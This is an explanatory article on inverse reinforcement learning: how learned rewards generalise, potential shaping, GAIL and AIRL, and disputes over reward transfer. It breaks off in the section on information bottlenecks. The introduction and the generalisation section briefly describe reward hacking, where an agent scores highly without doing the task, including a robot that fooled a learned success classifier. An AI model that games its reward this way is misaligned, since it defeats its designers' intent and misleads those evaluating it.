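# Generalisation of Learned Reward Functions in Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

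## Learning a reward from behaviour and reusing it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. A reward function scores what an agent does, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total score. IRL instead starts with recordings of someone doing a task well, such as a driver or a helicopter pilot, and infers a reward function that would explain what they did. Engineers can then train a new agent on that reward, including in situations the recordings never covered. The reward's generalisation is how well it works in those situations.

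People use IRL mainly because writing a reward by hand is hard. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares IRL with its counterpart in economics, repeat a point made in 2017 that it is unclear what formula would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. An agent may also find a way to score highly on a hand-written reward without doing what the designer wanted. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, add that reinforcement learning needs exploration, which can be costly or unsafe on a real machine. An expert may find it easier to show the task than to specify it.

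### States, actions and rewards

A small cart stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a charger in cell 5. The cart's current cell is its **state**. The cart has two **actions**, a left button and a right button. The **dynamics** are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. In this corridor, the right button moves the cart one cell right, and the left button moves it one cell left, except in cell 1, where a wall stops it. The **reward** is 1 for arriving at the charger, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else. A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy in this corridor is to press right everywhere.

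Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the reward at step t by γ to the power t, so the value of a policy π from a starting state s is

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E denotes the average over whatever chance is involved. With γ = 0.9, a cart that goes straight from cell 3 to the charger earns 0 on its first step and 1 on its second, for a total of 0.9. From cell 1 the trip takes four steps and the total is 0.729. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest value. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

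### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations, and it does not learn a reward. It treats each recorded state-action pair as a labelled example and trains a policy π to give the demonstrator's action a high probability in that state, by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. It needs no knowledge of the dynamics and no trial and error.

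Suppose the demonstrator always starts in cell 3. The recordings then show "right" in cells 3 and 4 and contain nothing about cells 1 and 2, so a cloned cart that strays into cell 2 has no training data for that cell. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a misaligned grasp, where a small error leads to a view absent from the training data and then to further errors. Ross and colleagues bounded the number of mistakes in 2011, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) restates their theorems. If a cloned policy errs at a rate ε on the demonstrator's own states, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε. If an expert instead labels the states that the policy itself reaches, a procedure called DAgger, the number grows only as Tε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, T²ε is 100 mistakes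 and Tε is one.

These are worst cases, and newer theoretical results differ between discrete and continuous problems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result that a different training loss can remove the dependence on task length in discrete problems, and a 2025 result that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure. In practice, cloning works well on some hard problems. *Physical AI* notes that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not.

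Cloning has another weakness that more data from the same corridor would not fix. If an electrician swaps the cart's motor wires, the right button moves the cart left. The cloned policy still presses right, so the cart rolls away from the charger. A new policy trained after the swap on "1 for arriving at the charger" would learn to press left. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a cloned policy is tied to the training dynamics, whereas a reward can in principle transfer to dynamics that the demonstrator never faced.

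### Ng and Russell's proposal and its difficulty

Stuart Russell described the inverse problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They argued, in a line quoted by Rawat and Rust, that the reward "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does. In the corridor example, one fact about the charger replaces a policy entry for every cell, and that fact remains true after the rewiring. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also attributes the argument about transfer to Russell, that a slight change in the noise of the dynamics can make a policy useless but leave the reward as valid as before.

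Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) call this a presupposition. The argument concerns the reward that the demonstrator actually pursues. A reward inferred from recordings shares its advantage only if it is close to that reward, and Ng and Russell themselves showed why it may not be. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behaviour. A reward of −1 for each press of the left button, and 0 otherwise, also accounts perfectly for a cart that always goes right. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data of the same kind does not remove it.

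Many rewards can fit the observed policy, so Ng and Russell chose one that separates that policy from its rivals by the largest margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a linear program that maximises the sum of the gaps in value between the demonstrator's action and the alternatives. This rules out the all-zero reward, whose margin is zero. The program also caps the size of the reward, since multiplying a reward by ten would multiply every gap by ten. A further penalty on the reward's total magnitude favours rewards that are zero in most states.

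Ng and Russell presented this rule as a heuristic. The demonstrator's real reward may not be the one with the widest margin, and the left-button penalty also has a fairly wide margin. Margins are also poorly suited to human data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that when people make mistakes, often no single reward makes their behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative.

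### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues built on *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Pieter Abbeel and Ng had assumed in 2004 that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles on a motorway or the number of left turns. Under that assumption, a learner whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's also matches the demonstrator's true reward. But many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same totals. Ziebart and colleagues settled the choice with the principle of maximum entropy: among all the probability distributions over trajectories with the right totals, take the one that commits itself to nothing else. That distribution has the form

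P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here ζ is a trajectory, f_ζ its feature totals, and θ the reward weights, so θ·f_ζ is the trajectory's reward. Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore gives a driver's poor choice a low probability rather than ruling it out. When actions have random outcomes, the formula is also multiplied by the probability of each transition, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

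The algorithm fits the weights by maximising the probability of the recorded trajectories. The gradient is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's expected totals, so the weight on a feature rises when the demonstrator collects more of it than the model predicts.

Their test used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. A maximum-margin method reached 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. Because the held-out trips were in the same city, the experiment supports generalisation only to new journeys under familiar dynamics.

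Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the approach's later causal version the most popular formulation of IRL at that time. Route choice has remained a prominent application. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters that learned from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They know of no larger published application.

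When training has converged and the feature totals match, the learner performs as well as the demonstrator whatever the demonstrator's actual weights are. This guarantee is useful for imitation, but it also means that good imitation does not establish whether the learned weights are right, which matters a great deal when they are reused.

### Potential shaping

Part of the ambiguity can be described exactly. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s', where the "potential" Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this does not change which policies are optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem to all changes that preserve optimal policies.

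In the proof, the first step of a trajectory adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms in s₁ cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving −Φ(s₀) and a remainder that discounting shrinks towards zero. Every trajectory from the same start therefore gains the same amount, which doesn't change which trajectory is best.

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of cells between the cart and the charger, so Φ is −2 in cell 3, −1 in cell 4 and 0 at the charger. Moving right from cell 3 now earns an extra 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and moving left earns an extra 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7. The direct run from cell 3 totals 2.9 instead of 0.9, and every other run from cell 3 also gains exactly 2.

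This holds under any dynamics, provided the added term is recomputed from the state the cart actually reaches. Many learned rewards depend only on the state and action, so they can include the term only as an average over the old dynamics, which is 1.1 for the right button in cell 3 and −0.7 for the left. Those values stay attached to the same buttons after the electrician's visit. When they are added to the true reward, a cart that starts in cell 3 and heads for the charger totals −0.52, while one that rolls to the far wall and keeps pressing the right button there totals 12.71. A learner trained on this reward would go to the wrong end of the corridor and stay there. Rawat and Rust state more generally that rewards differing by such a term imply identical behaviour under the dynamics of the recordings but can imply different behaviour under others.

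They also give an extreme case in which the learned reward is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s. In the maximum-entropy setting, optimising this reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. The reward contains the same information as a cloned policy, and it equals the true reward plus a shaping term computed under the old dynamics.

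### Rewards from comparisons

People can also teach a reward by choosing between two pieces of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* places this preference-based learning beside IRL, since both fit a reward to human data and then train a policy on it. The usual link between reward and choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

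P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two options, which for language models are typically two answers to the same prompt. The formula is the maximum-entropy model restricted to two trajectories. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by one unit, that option has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by three units, a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model, usually a neural network, to maximise the probability of the choices people made. The probabilities depend only on the difference R(A) − R(B), so the comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the reward.

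### Four meanings of "generalise"

Papers in this field use "generalisation" to mean several different things. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classifies policy generalisation by which part of the Markov decision process varies. A similar classification is useful for rewards, although a reward must also work when the learner changes.

The least demanding form of generalisation is to new states in the same environment. For example, a reward learned from runs that begin in cell 3 should still give sensible values to cells 1 and 2. Arora and Doshi define generalisation in roughly this way, as extrapolation to new starting points and to states and actions absent from the demonstrations. The taxi experiment is an example of this form.

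New dynamics are a harder test of a learned reward. The rewired cart is a crude example. Villin and colleagues mention a robotics lab that varies the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, and a driving simulator that varies the road conditions. In IRL papers, "transfer" usually means reusing a reward under new dynamics.

Engineers sometimes freeze a learned reward and use it to train a new policy, perhaps a more capable one, in the same environment. While optimising the reward, the new policy tries behaviour that neither the demonstrator nor the first policy produced, and the reward model may score some of it far too highly. Robohub's *end to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* shows a robot trained to push a green object onto a red marker, using a learned success classifier as its reward. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, and the classifier gave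 a success probability of 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training data contained no failures of that kind.

Finally, the objects or surroundings may look different but work as before. If a red poster hung over the charger in every demonstration, a reward network that reads camera images may have learned to give reward for the sight of the poster. The poster is an accidental feature, meaning that it accompanies good behaviour but is not part of what makes it good.

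A learned reward can succeed in one of these respects and fail in another. The left-button penalty works perfectly in cells 1 and 2 but fails when the wiring changes. A reward for reaching the poster still works after the rewiring, but fails when someone redecorates.

### Why a good policy is weak evidence for its reward

IRL experiments often report how well the policy performs at the end of training. In the original corridor, the true reward, the left-button penalty and the shaped reward all produce a cart that drives straight to the charger, so that score cannot distinguish between these rewards. Many methods, including the adversarial ones that appeared from 2016, also update the reward and the policy together. The final policy then results from a sequence of rewards, and the last one might not train the same policy from scratch.

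*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* adds two objections to judging a reward by the policy trained on it. A poor result may come from a bad reward or from a reinforcement-learning run that failed to optimise a good one, and the score does not show which. A good result applies only to the evaluation environment, and the same reward may encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different one.

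Comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number does not work either. Arora and Doshi explain that rescaling a reward by a positive factor or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. They recommend measuring the loss of value, which is the difference between the scores of the demonstrator's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. To test the learned reward itself, researchers can freeze it, train a new policy on it, and score that policy by the true reward. If the claim is that the reward transfers, they can train the new policy in a changed environment. This retraining test requires a true reward, so researchers mostly run it in simulators, where they wrote the reward themselves.

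## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and rewards that survive new dynamics, from 2016

Early IRL algorithms were slow on large problems because they had to run reinforcement learning again after each change to the reward, to find out what behaviour the new reward would produce. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) argued that this was unnecessary if the goal was only to imitate. Their method, GAIL, trains a policy directly from demonstrations and yields no reusable reward. A year later, other researchers redesigned GAIL's central component, a classifier, so that it would contain a reusable reward.

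### Generative adversarial imitation learning

GAIL compares two policies by how often each one takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

which is a count of visits in which later visits weigh less. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's measure has copied the demonstrator's policy.

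Ho and Ermon proved that maximum-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to this kind of matching. If nothing restricts the reward, the final policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Exact matching is a poor goal when there are few recordings, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action that the recordings happen to miss. GAIL therefore minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that a classifier can estimate from samples. It repeats three steps:

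1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a discriminator D(s,a) to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas use the opposite labels.)
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward.

In an example with three states, the agent starts in S, where "left" leads to A and "right" leads to B, and then stays where it is. The reward is 1 per step in A and 0 in S and B, and γ is 0.9. A demonstrator who always goes left has an occupancy of 1 for "left" in S and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for A. A learner that chooses at random has an occupancy of 0.5 for each action in S and 4.5 for each of A and B. The best possible discriminator outputs ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and ρ_π is the learner's. This is 2/3 for "left"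 and for A, and 0 for "right" and for B. The learner therefore receives a reward of about 1.1 for going left and 0 for going right, so it goes left more often.

When the learner matches the demonstrator, their occupancies are equal and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything they do. The reward is then constant, so it favours no policy over another. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. Stopping training early does not solve the problem in general. Rawat and Rust explain that the discriminator then approximates a ratio of occupancy measures, which depend on the training dynamics.

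A constant reward can produce a respectable benchmark score. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a fixed positive reward for every step is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls.

GAIL worked well as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On most of the harder tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. On a simple arm-reaching task, though, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much trial and error in the simulator as training the demonstrator on the true reward.

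### A reward inside the discriminator

Fu and colleagues called their method adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It builds on a 2016 proposal by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, which uses the maximum-entropy model with a learned reward f at each step, so a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(Σ f) times its transition probabilities. The learner produces the same trajectory with a probability equal to the same transition probabilities multiplied by its own action probabilities π(a|s). The ideal classifier's odds are the ratio of the two. The transition probabilities cancel, which leaves

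log odds = Σₜ [ f(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] + constant.

A classifier with this structure has to learn f in order to classify well, and it does not need to know the dynamics. Finn and colleagues had proposed classifying whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues tried that, the estimates were so noisy that learning was very poor. AIRL classifies single steps instead:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) ).

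Only f is trainable here, since π(a|s) is the known probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the one-step formula as a local surrogate. An exact classifier for single steps would also need to account for how often each policy reaches s.

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Maximising the total reward means maximising f plus a bonus for entropy (randomness in the policy's actions), as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

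At the optimum, AIRL's discriminator D also outputs 0.5 everywhere. This requires exp f(s,a) to equal π(a|s), and by then π is the demonstrator's policy, so f has converged to the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. f therefore remains informative after D has become constant. However, it is the extreme case of a shaped reward, which is valid in the original environment but tied to its dynamics. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, f is the advantage function, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a and acting well afterwards, and V(s) is the value of the state.

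In the three-state world, A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Going left from S is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0, so V(S) is 9. The advantage is 0 for "left" and −9 for "right", ignoring a difference of about 0.0001 from the entropy term. The advantage is also 0 in A and B, where the agent has no choice.

If someone swaps the effects of the two actions, "left" leads to B and "right" leads to A. The learned reward is still 0 for "left" and −9 for "right", so a new agent trained on it goes left and ends up in B, which gives no reward. With a reward based on the state, 1 for A and 0 for the others, "right" is worth 9 after the swap, so the agent goes to A.

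### Separating the reward from the shaping

To obtain a reward of that kind, Fu and colleagues split f into two learned functions of the state:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The terms in h have the form of potential shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form as g plus the terms in h. Training could therefore end with g equal to the true reward and h equal to the value function. The engineers would then discard h and use g in the new environment.

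AIRL's training loop resembles GAIL's. In each iteration, it collects trajectories from the current policy, trains g and h together by classifying steps as the demonstrator's or the learner's, computes f − log π as the reward, and updates the policy with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

In the three-state world, the split recovers the true difference in reward between A and B. The advantages of "left" and "right" differ by 9. Since g(S) and h(S) are the same for both actions, 0.9 × [h(A) − h(B)] = 9, so h(A) exceeds h(B) by 10. Staying in A has an advantage of 0, so g(A) = 0.1 × h(A), and likewise g(B) = 0.1 × h(B). Therefore g(A) exceeds g(B) by 1, as in the true reward.

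The agent never returns to S, so the data determine only the difference between g(S) and h(S), not g(S) itself, and training might end with g(S) = 5. This is harmless after the swap, because the agent passes through S once whichever way it goes. But if a new environment allowed the agent to wait in S, and g were 1 in A, it would stay in S for ever.

### When the separation works

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of dynamics, if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the training dynamics are "decomposable". If IRL then finds a state-only reward that gives the right optimal policy, that reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it is disentangled for all dynamics. Conversely, Theorem 5.2 states that a reward that is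 disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

Theorem 5.2 is correct for rewards that depend on the state and action alone, but it is stated for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Potential shaping that uses the actual next state is a counterexample to this broader version, because it gives a reward that is disentangled but not state-only. Gleave and Toyer prove that this shaping also preserves maximum-entropy policies.

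The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Links are also transitive, so if u is linked to v and v to w, then u is linked to w.

Gleave and Toyer's version of the proof shows what the links do. Suppose two state-only rewards, r and r', give the same maximum-entropy policy under deterministic dynamics. Then there is a function φ such that

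r'(s) − r(s) + φ(s) = γφ(s')

for every state s' that the agent can reach from s in one step. The left side does not depend on the action, so φ must have the same value at every state reachable from s. Links carry this equality from state to state until φ is constant everywhere, and then r' and r differ only by a constant.

Simple environments can fail the condition. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid coloured like a chessboard, on which every action moves the agent to an adjacent square. Each move takes the agent to a square of the opposite colour, so no link connects the two colours. Suppose a learned reward is 1.9 too high on every white square and 1.9 too low on every black one. With γ = 0.9, every endless path from a white square gains 1.9 − 1.71 + 1.539 − … = 1, so the error does not change which path is best and cannot be detected from demonstrations. If a new environment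 adds a "stay" action, the agent can collect the extra 1.9 at every step by standing still on a white square.

Adding the "stay" action to the training environment would have linked all the squares. The cart's corridor satisfies the condition because pressing left in cell 1 also leaves the cart where it is, which links the odd cells to the even ones. Fu and colleagues state that all their test environments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks do, including tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that much of this research uses.

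The lecture note gives four conditions under which AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant:

- The true reward and g depend only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- Every state can follow some other state or itself, and links connect them all.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.

If any one of these conditions fails, the ambiguity from potential shaping can return. The state-only condition excludes tasks where the demonstrator cares about effort or fuel, since both depend on the action.

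Random dynamics cause two problems. First, the advantage of an action is a single number, but AIRL's f changes with the state the agent reaches, so f may be unable to equal the advantage. The lecture note describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that fixes this mismatch by learning a model of the dynamics and replacing h(s') with its predicted average. The second problem remains, because two actions with different outcomes can still have the same average of h, and then the data do not determine how much of f is reward and how much is shaping.

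The fourth condition is also hard to guarantee. Gleave and Toyer note that f need not be an advantage function at any point during training, so the theory describes what AIRL would have learned if it converged but does not show that it converges.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues trained their demonstrators on a known reward, hid that reward from AIRL, and later used it to score new policies. They began with random environments of 16 states and 4 actions, where one state gives a reward of 1. State-only AIRL recovered this reward. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage. The researchers then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the frozen rewards. The state-only reward produced an optimal policy, while the state-action reward produced one only slightly better than random.

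The next environment was a small maze. During training, the agent had to go around a wall on the left to reach the goal, and in the test it had to go around on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the agent to the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged the old route, which was blocked in the test maze. GAIL's policy scored −29.9 when it was moved unchanged to the test maze. Finn and colleagues' trajectory-based method scored −40.2 with state-action rewards and −41.8 with state-only rewards.

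The most difficult test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. Under a new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs.

| What the researchers transferred to the disabled ant | Mean score over 5 runs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
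| Trajectory-based reward, state-only | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-based reward, state and action | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

The AIRL reward was the only learned one that made the ant move forwards, but the new policy reached only 41% of the score achievable with the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe their transfer results as "optimal or near-optimal", which does not fit this figure. The GAIL row is not comparable with the others, because it shows that the old policy failed on the new body and does not test GAIL's discriminator as a reward.

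On ordinary imitation tasks, AIRL with a state-action reward performed about as well as GAIL. The state-only version was usually slightly worse, but on the simulated half-cheetah it was much worse, scoring 891.9 against 1,839.8 for the state-action version. Restricting the reward to depend only on state, which lets it transfer to new dynamics, can therefore make imitation harder.

### Later reports of poor transfer

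Several later papers used AIRL as a baseline and found that its rewards transferred badly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected these criticisms and tried to answer them.

Some of these papers proposed successors to AIRL. *f-IRL* (2020) learns a single fixed reward function, instead of using a discriminator's output, which keeps changing during training. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as calculating how a change in the reward would alter the divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's state distributions, then adjusting the reward to reduce that divergence. Its guarantee for new dynamics comes from AIRL. *f-IRL* restates Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 and refers to Fu and colleagues for the proofs, so the guarantee also depends on decomposability.

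Other researchers kept AIRL but changed the algorithm that trains the policy. Fu and colleagues had used an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from trajectories that the current policy has just produced. In 2020, Arnob proposed off-policy AIRL, which uses soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC also learns from stored trajectories, so it needs fewer new trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Arnob's paper and two from 2022 found that AIRL with SAC still transferred poorly.

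Zhang and colleagues trained AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), running several policy updates for each discriminator update to limit overfitting. A 2018 version of AIRL addressed the same problem with an information bottleneck. They found that SAC improved imitation. On four MuJoCo tasks, AIRL learned faster with SAC than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, and came close to the demonstrator's performance. But the rewards it learned with SAC transferred badly.

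Their explanation is the entropy bonus in SAC. They prove that if AIRL with SAC reproduces the demonstrator's policy π*, the learned reward is

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[φ(s')] − φ(s) + γα E[log π*(a'|s')],

where α is the weight SAC gives to entropy. The last term depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the training dynamics. With PPO, they argue, it disappears, and decomposability removes the terms in φ.

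The theorem assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward alone while the learner maximises reward plus entropy. If both maximise the same mixture, as in Fu and colleagues' original setting, the entropy terms cancel and the extra term vanishes. AIRL's policy reward also already contains −log π, so PPO receives an entropy bonus too, and SAC adds another. The result shows that mismatched assumptions about the demonstrator can contaminate the reward, but it does not prove that SAC always does so.

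The experiments are better evidence for the practical advice, which is to learn the reward with PPO and then train the new policy with SAC. Zhang and colleagues tested all four combinations of PPO and SAC, with five random seeds, on five transfers: three between mazes, one to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Their recommended combination came close to SAC trained on the true reward in every case. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly with either algorithm. Using PPO for both steps worked well in the original maze test but did worse than the recommended combination elsewhere. Some earlier reports of poor transfer may therefore reflect a weak algorithm in the new environment as well as a bad reward.

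The recommended combination also performed consistently with rewards saved at six points late in training, so its success did not depend on stopping training at one particular point.

In a companion paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two of the same researchers and a colleague give the same advice but explain it differently (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024). They attribute SAC's failure to its use of old data. They argue that off-policy algorithms must reweight each stored action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it, and that these ratios make the updates noisy. However, the equation for SAC in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains no such ratio, so the calculation does not apply directly to the algorithm in the experiments. There is reasonable evidence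 that PPO learns rewards that transfer better in these maze and ant tasks, but the cause is still unclear.

### The rank condition

Both papers also replace decomposability with a condition on a matrix. Let P contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the demonstrator's policy chooses the actions. Let I be the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. The new condition is

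rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

It means that a function φ can satisfy Pφ = φ only if φ is constant, so there must not be two separate regions that the demonstrator can enter but never leave.

Zhang and colleagues support the change with a three-state counterexample. The first and third states are traps. From the middle state, the agent moves to the first, stays, or moves to the third, each with probability 1/3. The middle state can lead to all three, so they are linked and the dynamics are decomposable. But φ can have different values in the two traps, so the rank is 1 when it should be 2. They conclude that AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward here.

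Whether that is correct depends on which action causes which move, which P does not specify. Suppose the middle state has three buttons, one for each outcome, and the demonstrator presses each a third of the time. The dynamics are then deterministic, so the argument from links applies and AIRL's optimum determines the reward up to a constant. If every button instead triggers the same random draw among the outcomes, the demonstrator's choices give no information about which trap has the higher reward, and no method could recover the reward from them. P is identical in both cases. The counterexample shows that decomposability is insufficient when the dynamics are random, which is consistent with the lecture note's requirement of deterministic dynamics.

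The rank condition can also hold where recovery is impossible. Gleave and Toyer describe a two-state world in which the agent can only move back and forth. Here P − I has rank 1, which is |S| − 1, so the condition holds. But the agent never has a choice, so its behaviour is compatible with any reward. The mistake in the proof is to average over the demonstrator's actions. AIRL's equation has to hold for each action separately, and the comparison between actions determines φ.

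In the companion paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the rank condition as necessary and sufficient, and study how often it holds when P is unknown. They treat every possible row of transition probabilities as equally likely and analyse the matrix as the number of states grows. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches different directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. They prove that one singular value of P − I is exactly 0 and that, with high probability, all the others are close to 1, within a distance that shrinks roughly as |S|^(−1/4). Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agreed with this result. It also holds with a limited number of obstacles, which they represent as impossible moves, although wider barriers push some singular values further from 1.

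They infer from this that AIRL's framework is sound and that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The mathematics does not support a conclusion this strong. A random matrix of this kind lets the agent jump from almost any state to any other, whereas a robot or a maze runner can move only to nearby states. And the rank condition can hold even when the reward is unrecoverable, so showing that it usually holds does not show that AIRL usually recovers the reward.

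Demonstrations recorded under more than one set of dynamics can provide comparisons that a single environment lacks. In November 2026, Villin and colleagues proposed a way to choose which dynamics to record next, so that learning a transferable reward takes fewer demonstrations.

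## The information bottleneck in reward learning, from 2018

Adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL need a discriminator that is accurate, but not too accurate. Early in training, the learner behaves nothing like the demonstrator, so a large discriminator network can soon separate the two almost perfectly. It then gives nearly the same output for everything the learner does.

Suppose a simulated acrobat tries a backflip twice, landing on its head the first time and almost succeeding the second. A very accurate discriminator gives the attempts probabilities D of 0.0001 and 0.001 of coming from the demonstrator. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is then about 0.0001 and 0.001, a difference that random variation can easily hide. If the discriminator had output 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the rewards would have been about 0.22 and 0.36, and reinforcement learning would have favoured the better attempt.

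Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou analysed the same problem in image generation in 2017. They showed that if real and generated samples do not overlap, a perfect discriminator exists and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which leaves the generator no direction in which to improve. They proposed adding noise to the discriminator's inputs to make the two sets overlap, but the right amount is hard to choose because a little noise has no effect if the sets are far apart.

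In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) put the noise inside the discriminator and adjusted it automatically to limit how much information about the input could get through. They applied this bottleneck to GAIL (as VAIL), AIRL (as VAIRL) and image generators. They reported that it improved imitation and produced rewards that transfer better, though the evidence for improved imitation is much stronger.

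### Measuring and limiting the information

In the discriminator, an encoder turns an input x, such as a description of the acrobat's pose, into a list of numbers z, and a classifier estimates from z alone whether x came from the demonstrator. The encoder is stochastic. For each input, it outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for every number in the list and draws z from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, so a larger variance makes z a noisier encoding of x.

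Mutual information measures how much z reveals about x:

I(X; Z) = E[ log q(z|x) − log q(z) ].

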